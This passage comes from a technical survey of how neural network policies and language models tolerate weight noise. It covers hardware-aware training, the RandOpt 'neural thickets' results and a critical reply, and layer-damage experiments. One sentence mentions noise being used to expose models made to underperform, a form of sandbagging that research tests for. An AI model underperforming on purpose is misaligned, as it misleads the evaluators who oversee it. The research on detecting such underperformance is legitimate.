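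Hardware-aware training prepares a network for these errors. In its basic form, the training program adds simulated hardware noise to the weights, computes the output and the gradient with the noisy weights, and applies the update to the clean ones. It draws new noise for each batch, so over many batches the network learns to work with typical errors rather than one particular set.

The errors usually scale with the largest weight that a group of devices must represent. Suppose the error is 3% of that weight and a typical weight is 0.06. If the largest weight is 0.24, the error is 0.0072, or 12% of a typical weight. A single outlier of 1.2 would raise the error to 60% of a typical weight. Hardware-aware training therefore often clips large weights as well as adding noise.

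Most of this work concerns image classifiers and language models that process one input at a time. Applying noise to a policy only during the update would leave out the errors that build up over an episode. Keeping the same noise sample while the policy acts, as Wang and colleagues do with their channels, would match the hardware more closely.

Their tests of rounding weights in groups of 128 are the closest measured result for policies, although the tests concern digital memory. With 6 bits, the step between allowed values is 1/31 of the group's largest weight, which gives a typical error of 0.9% of that weight. The error is about 0.2% with 8 bits and about 4% with 4 bits.

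| Precision | Typical error, as a share of the largest weight | WebShop success, ordinary training | WebShop success, SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | – | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| 8 bits | 0.2% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| 6 bits | 0.9% | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 bits | 4% | 9.6% | 8.2% |

An analogue error of 3% would lie between the last two rows, where SPrPO's advantage disappears. This comparison covers only the size of the error. Rounding always changes the same weights in the same way, but each analogue chip would have different random errors, so some chips might work much better than others.

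### What tolerance costs

A policy that has to work under noise may need to accept a lower return when there is no noise, as on the narrowing ridge that evolution strategies failed to climb. *SHAPO* (2026), which applies SAM to safe exploration, argues that this sacrifice can be worthwhile. It prefers a policy with a lower return if that policy's worst neighbour does better than the worst neighbour of the alternative, because the real environment and the deployed policy will differ somewhat from the simulated ones.

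In most of these experiments, training for tolerance did not reduce undisturbed performance. SAM raised the undisturbed return of all three robots, and SPrPO raised the undisturbed success rate in both environments. These gains are consistent with a trade-off, because ordinary training rarely reaches the best possible policy, and a perturbation can improve the search enough to outweigh the performance lost to tolerance. Some policies also gain tolerance without losing performance. Of the two one-weight controllers in the theory section, the more stable one earned just as much as the other.

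The cost appears when the training noise is too strong or in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues varied SPrPO's base noise level in WebShop:

| Base training noise | Success, undisturbed | Success with channel noise, σ = 0.2 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 18.7% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 55.3% | 17.7% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 30.1% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 48.3% | 25.9% | 54% |
| 0.2, without protecting sensitive channels | 48.8% | 27.1% | 55% |

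The agents in the last two rows keep the largest share of their performance, but they start so much lower that they still perform worse under noise than SPrPO's standard setting. Choosing by retained performance alone would therefore select the wrong agent. The bottom row also shows that most of the gain under noise remains without protecting the sensitive channels, and that protecting them mainly restores 11 points of undisturbed success. With three training runs per row, the smaller differences are uncertain.

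Policies for harder tasks seem to tolerate less noise. Moure and colleagues found that complex and unstable tasks needed a higher limit on |μ|/σ, which means less noise, and that their walker was the most sensitive to this setting. SPrPO's training steps took 67% longer in ALFWorld and 78% longer in WebShop, mostly because it needs another pass through the data to measure the channels' sensitivity.

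### Whether tolerance carries over to changed environments

A heavier torso, like weight noise, causes errors that persist. The same torque moves the robot less at every stride, so the errors can build up, unlike those from independent action noise. Tolerance of weight noise might therefore help more with a changed body than with random action noise. Lee and Yoon's results are consistent with this. On Walker2D, training with SAM removed the whole loss from the heavier torso, but the policy still lost 60% of its return under action noise. However, the two disturbances aren't matched in size, and the paper argues only informally that flat rewards protect against changed dynamics.

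Moure and colleagues tested the same idea on a physical cart-pole. They trained policies in a simulation that used the real machine's measured properties, then ran each policy on the machine for 30 trials of 10 seconds with the weight noise switched off. They report that only the policy trained with regulated weight noise transferred successfully, and that its swing-up success rate was 43% higher than the best alternative's. Since the noise was off during the trials, the benefit came from training with noise.

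Both studies show that one training method can produce tolerance of several disturbances, but not that tolerance of weight noise causes tolerance of the others, or that measuring it would predict how well a policy performs in a new environment. Other methods reached similar results without perturbing weights. RARL kept 99% of its return with the heavier torso on Walker2D, and maximum-entropy training scored 301 in the altered walker environments, compared with 311 for training with noisy weights. A test of the prediction would need to measure the degradation curves of many policies with similar returns from one training method, then check whether the more tolerant policies also do better when the torso is heavier or the floor more slippery.

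## Language models under weight noise

Most tests of weight noise on language models use question answering rather than multi-step tasks like those of the agents in the previous section. A model that answers a question is still a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest logit. The chosen token becomes part of the next observation. The return is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the accuracy on a set of questions is the mean return.

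While a language model answers a question, nothing changes except the text it writes. A perturbed model can make a mistake in its working and build on it, much as a robot can drift into an unfamiliar posture. But it can also notice the mistake, and its errors don't carry over to the next question. High accuracy under noise is therefore only weak evidence that the model would cope in an environment that reacts to its errors.

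### Noisy copies that beat the original

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added absolute Gaussian noise to all the weights of pretrained language models and found that many of the copies did better than the original. Their main measurements use Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and a noise scale of σ = 0.005. If s is the score on a task, they define the solution density as

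δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

which is the share of noisy copies that beat the original by at least m. For two tasks, they give the share of 500 copies that at least matched the original (m = 0). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The remaining 36% and 40% of the largest model's copies did worse. The density also increased with size for larger margins, such as an improvement of five percentage points.

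This is the opposite of what the theory section's rule of thumb predicts for wider networks. If noise left a model's ability unchanged and only altered which borderline questions it got right, about half the copies would match or beat the original, so a share of 60% is less surprising than it sounds. The largest model's results are therefore mostly evidence that it tolerates this noise well. Unlike a degradation curve, the share doesn't show how much worse the other copies performed.

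Gan and Isola next examined whether the better copies are better at everything. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, which cover mathematics, programming, ordering the sentences of a story and classifying chemical reactions. They then subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1, which gives 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. The result increased with model size, which they take as evidence that the copies are specialists. They call the region around a large model's weights a "thicket" of task experts.

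Copies may also rank differently from task to task by chance. If noise barely affects a large model, the differences between its copies on any task are mostly luck, and a copy that gets lucky on chemistry questions is no more likely to get lucky on algebra. Showing that a copy is a specialist requires testing whether it stays ahead on new questions of the same type.

### The one-dimensional experiment

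To find out what produces a thicket, Gan and Isola built a much smaller example. They trained a simple network to predict the next value of a curve from the values before it, and let it extend the curve by feeding its own predictions back in. They then gave it the start of a straight line, made 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.002, and compared the copies' continuations. The outcome depended on the training:

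- Without any training, noise of this size barely changed the predictions. Larger noise did change them, but no copy continued the line well. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
- After training on a mixture of curves (sine waves, lines, square waves and others), the copies continued the line in many different ways, and the best five fitted it well. This is the thicket regime.
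- After training on lines alone, the original network already continued the line almost perfectly, so no copy could improve on it. This is the plateau regime.

The best five of 1,000 copies for one particular line would fit it well partly by luck. Gan and Isola therefore also selected copies on some curves and tested them on new curves of the same type. The selected copies still outperformed the network trained on the mixture.

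A walker trained on a single task is closest to the plateau regime, because training has pushed its weights towards a peak for that task. A language model is pretrained to predict all kinds of text, so its weights need not be at a peak for Countdown. The trace of the Hessian for Countdown accuracy can therefore be positive, and by the second-order estimate, noise can then raise the average score.

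### Selecting copies and letting them vote

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies, each with σ = 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. On each new question, let the 50 copies vote, and return the most common answer.

On Countdown, RandOpt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6% and that of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0%. PPO brought OLMo to only 69.0%, but that figure used one answer per question, while RandOpt used a vote over 50 answers. With voting, PPO reached about 79%.

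With RandOpt, even the smallest Qwen model improved from 39.9% to 54.1% on GSM8K, although none of its noisy copies had matched the original there at σ = 0.005. RandOpt's smaller noise and its vote probably both contribute to the difference, so a low density at one σ doesn't mean that noise is useless at every σ.

Part of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K comes from better formatting. The prompt requires the final answer to follow a particular marker, and a strict checker rejects a correct number that appears elsewhere. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt turned 31% of the test questions from wrong to right. Of those 31 percentage points, 19 came from questions where the original model had given the right number in the wrong format, and 12 from questions where it had got the number wrong. Noise has also sometimes raised the scores of models that developers had made to underperform, but a later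 test found this effect unreliable.

### The average copy and the best copy

RandOpt's accuracy is not the accuracy of a typical noisy copy, or even of the best one. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, repeated the experiments and measured the three separately for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% |
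| Average of random noisy copies | 69.4% |
| Average of copies from the selected 50 | 69.7% |
| Vote of the selected 50 | 90.8% |

The first three rows use 200 new questions and the last uses the full test set, on which the original model scored 66.6%. The noise raised the score by 1.7 points on average, or three to four questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. Selection added another 0.3 points, and nearly all the improvement came from the vote.

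The best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck can produce such a gap. A model with a true accuracy of 68% has a standard error of 3.3 points on 200 questions, so if 2,000 equally good models each answered their own 200 questions, the best score would be roughly 11 points above the average. RandOpt's copies all answer the same questions, which leaves less room for luck, but a copy's selection score is still a poor guide to its ability. *Neural Thickets* reports that the best single copy sometimes does substantially better than the original, so the small gain here may not be typical. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) uses a more guided search for one strong copy.

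Voting helps because the copies make different mistakes. If 40% of the copies find the right answer to a question and the rest spread their votes over ten wrong answers, the right answer wins even though most of the copies are wrong.

Averaging the copies' weights has no such effect. The noise in 50 unrelated draws mostly cancels, leaving a single model with about a seventh of the original noise. Dufour and colleagues found that this averaged model scored 68.4%, close to the unperturbed model. Anyone deploying a single noisy network should therefore expect roughly the accuracy in the middle rows of the table, not the 90.8%.

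### The same gains without weight noise

Dufour and colleagues dispute the claim that RandOpt works because experts surround the pretrained weights, though they don't dispute that it works. They first perturbed only part of the network. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and perturbing any single block recovered much of the gain on Countdown. Even perturbing one component of the first block, such as a weight matrix, recovered at least 85% of the gain.

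They then left the weights unchanged and made each "copy" by adding a random number to the logit of every token. These numbers, the copy's bias, stayed the same at every step and for every question, so one copy might always lean slightly towards "so" over "therefore". Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt. For comparison, they also took a vote of 50 answers, without any selection, from ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

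The next table gives some of the results they obtained with the original study's code and settings. The last three columns are votes.

| Model | Task | Original | Weight noise | Fixed token bias | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| | GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| | MATH-500 (competition maths) | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
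| | MBPP (programming) | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| | USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| | GSM8K | 60.4% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| | USPTO | 6.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2.5% |

Weight noise and the token bias were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The bias did better in three and worse in three. For the stronger model, ordinary sampling also came close on most tasks, so most of its gain comes from varying the answers and taking a vote. Selection matters more for the weaker model, whose answers on Countdown are too unreliable for an unfiltered vote.

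The weaker model's chemistry results show how a high-scoring copy can be useless. The task has ten reaction classes, and always naming the most common one scores exactly 31.9%. All three Qwen models in the comparison ended up at this score with weight noise. For the model in the table, this is a fivefold increase, even though a constant answer would score the same. The result resembles the output collapse of a perturbed Atari agent that keeps pressing one button, except that here the collapse raises the score.

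Weight noise and a token bias can have similar effects because weight noise affects the answer only through the logits. For small σ, the noise changes the logits by about σJε, where J is the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Dufour and colleagues computed this linear estimate and checked how often it predicted the new token when noise changed the model's choice. The estimate was right 90% of the time at σ = 0.001, 76% at 0.002, 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. It therefore works at the smaller noise scales in RandOpt but not at σ = 0.005, which Gan and Isola used to measure density.

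The bias is also a simple model of a persistent error. In a worked example from the reply, the right answer is token A followed by token B, and the model slightly prefers the right token each time. With fresh noise at each step, it writes AB 36% of the time, more often than any other pair. With fixed noise, a copy that leans towards A tends to write A twice, so AB appears only 20% of the time, AA and BB appear 40% each, and a vote gives the wrong answer. If the right answer is AA, fixed noise helps. Persistent errors are therefore less clearly harmful in a language model than in a walking robot.

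### Which claims survive

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains with the original code. Their reply doesn't refute the claim that larger models have more copies that match or beat the original, because it didn't repeat that measurement and its language experiments stop at 7 billion weights. One of its results even supports a high density of such copies. When noise affected only one of several weight matrices in the first block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, between 92% and 98% of the copies beat the original on the 200 selection questions.

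The claim that these copies are specialists is weaker. On new Countdown questions, selected copies were barely better than random ones, although specialists would be expected to do better. Dufour and colleagues also found that the selected noise directions were no more alike than random directions, but this test could hardly have detected a shared useful direction. Two draws that both move two standard deviations along the same direction would still be almost exactly perpendicular in a space with 7 billion dimensions.

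RandOpt's advantage over ordinary sampling mostly disappears for strong models. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a sampling vote scored 66.8% in Gan and Isola's study and 92.0% in the reply. Different sampling settings may explain the gap, but the original study's baseline was clearly too weak to show that weight noise was necessary.

The reply also tested an image model with 6.7 billion weights on photographs that differed from its training data. Weight noise improved accuracy on the worst-affected group of images by at most one point, while biasing the output improved it by five or six points. These results do not rule out useful structure near pretrained weights, as Dufour and colleagues acknowledge, but they do mean that a rise in the voted score is not evidence of it.

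### Damaging one layer at a time

The noise in these experiments is small. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used far stronger noise to damage a model and compare its errors with those of people who had lost language abilities after a stroke. Their model, LLaVA 1.6, has a language network with 13 billion weights in 40 layers. They had it name the objects in 175 pictures.

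Each run added relative noise to a single layer, with σ between 1.1 and 2.0 and noise in 10% to 100% of the layer's units. With 50 random seeds, the experiment included about 37 million picture-naming attempts. Even the lowest σ flips the sign of about 18% of the affected weights, and the highest flips about 31%. The mildest setting lowered the share of correct names by only 5 to 10 percentage points, because it affected a tenth of one layer. At the most severe setting, 10–25% of names were correct, and most errors were missing responses or weren't real words.

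The position of the damaged layer made a large difference. The paper gives these approximate averages over all the noise settings:

| Damaged layer | Correct | No response |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–5 (nearest the input) | 25% | 55% |
| Layer 39 (nearest the output) | 80% | 5% |

Errors in an early layer pass through all later layers, which can amplify them. Damage to the middle layers produced the widest variety of mistakes, including names of related objects. Averaging over the whole network would hide these differences, as would perturbing only one part of it.

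The paper's degradation curves show the shape of the model's output probabilities rather than its accuracy. One plots spectral flatness, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Flatness averaged 0.27 for correct names, 0.39 for names of related objects and 0.83 for invented words. As noise increased, flatness rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, more steeply when the noise was in an early layer.

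Yang and colleagues conclude from the smooth curves that the noise has no catastrophic or discontinuous effects. But they also describe the model's failures on individual pictures as a binary collapse, in which it gives no response or produces unstructured output. Both can be true because averaging over many pictures and noise draws can hide abrupt failures, as it can in Jerge and Evans's curves.

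### Why language models may tolerate noise differently

Comparing σ directly between language models and robots would be misleading because their weights can differ in size. By the rule of thumb for initial weights, a layer with 4,096 inputs starts with weights of around 1/64, so σ = 0.005 is about a third of a typical initial weight. In the humanoid's 256-unit layers, σ = 0.02 is also about a third. By this crude standard, the largest Qwen models and the humanoid policies received similar noise. Most noisy copies of the largest Qwen model did at least as well as the original, while the humanoid policies from some training methods did much worse. But trained weights can differ greatly from their initial size, and nobody appears to have tested both kinds of policy with noise scaled to their actual weights.

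Pretraining is one possible cause of a difference in noise tolerance. The one-dimensional experiment suggests that training on varied data helps a network still do something sensible when its weights are perturbed. But more pretraining doesn't necessarily increase tolerance. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added Gaussian noise to models at different stages of pretraining and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For noise of a fixed size, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the amount of training text.

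Early in training, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to weight noise grows, so even its noisy copies get better. Later this can reverse. In an invented example, more training lowers the original model's perplexity from 12 to 11 but raises the perplexity added by noise from 1 to 3, so the noisy copies go from 13 to 14. The reversal comes earlier with stronger noise. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) offers two explanations, which it labels as speculative. The loss landscape, which is the counterpart of the return landscape for text prediction, may keep getting sharper during training. Alternatively, features that the model learns late may depend on earlier ones, so damage to the early features also harms the later ones.

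According to the same paper, sensitivity should grow with the number of training tokens per weight, which could explain part of the effect of scale. If Qwen models of different sizes were trained on similar amounts of text, the larger ones had fewer tokens per weight and should tolerate more noise for that reason alone. Larger models also give better answers before noise is added, and it takes more noise to change the choice of token when the best token leads by a wider margin. Size alone is unlikely to make a network robust, since deeper control networks had narrower peaks in the maps by Sullivan and colleagues. No experiment has varied size, training data and task separately.

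In principle, the most plausible reason language models tolerate weight noise better than robot policies is that they have no physical instability to contend with. A small change in a logit has no effect unless it changes which token ranks highest, and even then the meaning often stays the same. In a robot, any change in torque alters the motion at least slightly, and gravity can amplify the result. Errors can also grow in generated text. Dufour and colleagues measured the accuracy of their linear estimate on fixed text, and they warn that small differences may grow once a model continues from its own words.

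Tests on multi-step tasks could help separate these causes, but tests that add independent Gaussian noise to every weight of a language-model agent are hard to find. Wang and colleagues instead added noise to the network's channels, and tested agents on shopping tasks of up to 15 steps and household tasks of up to 50. Agents with ordinary training lost a larger share of their success on the shopping tasks, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, although the two environments differ in many other ways. A more informative experiment would give the same noisy copies of a model both single questions and long tasks, and check whether the copies that still answer correctly are also the ones that finish the tasks.
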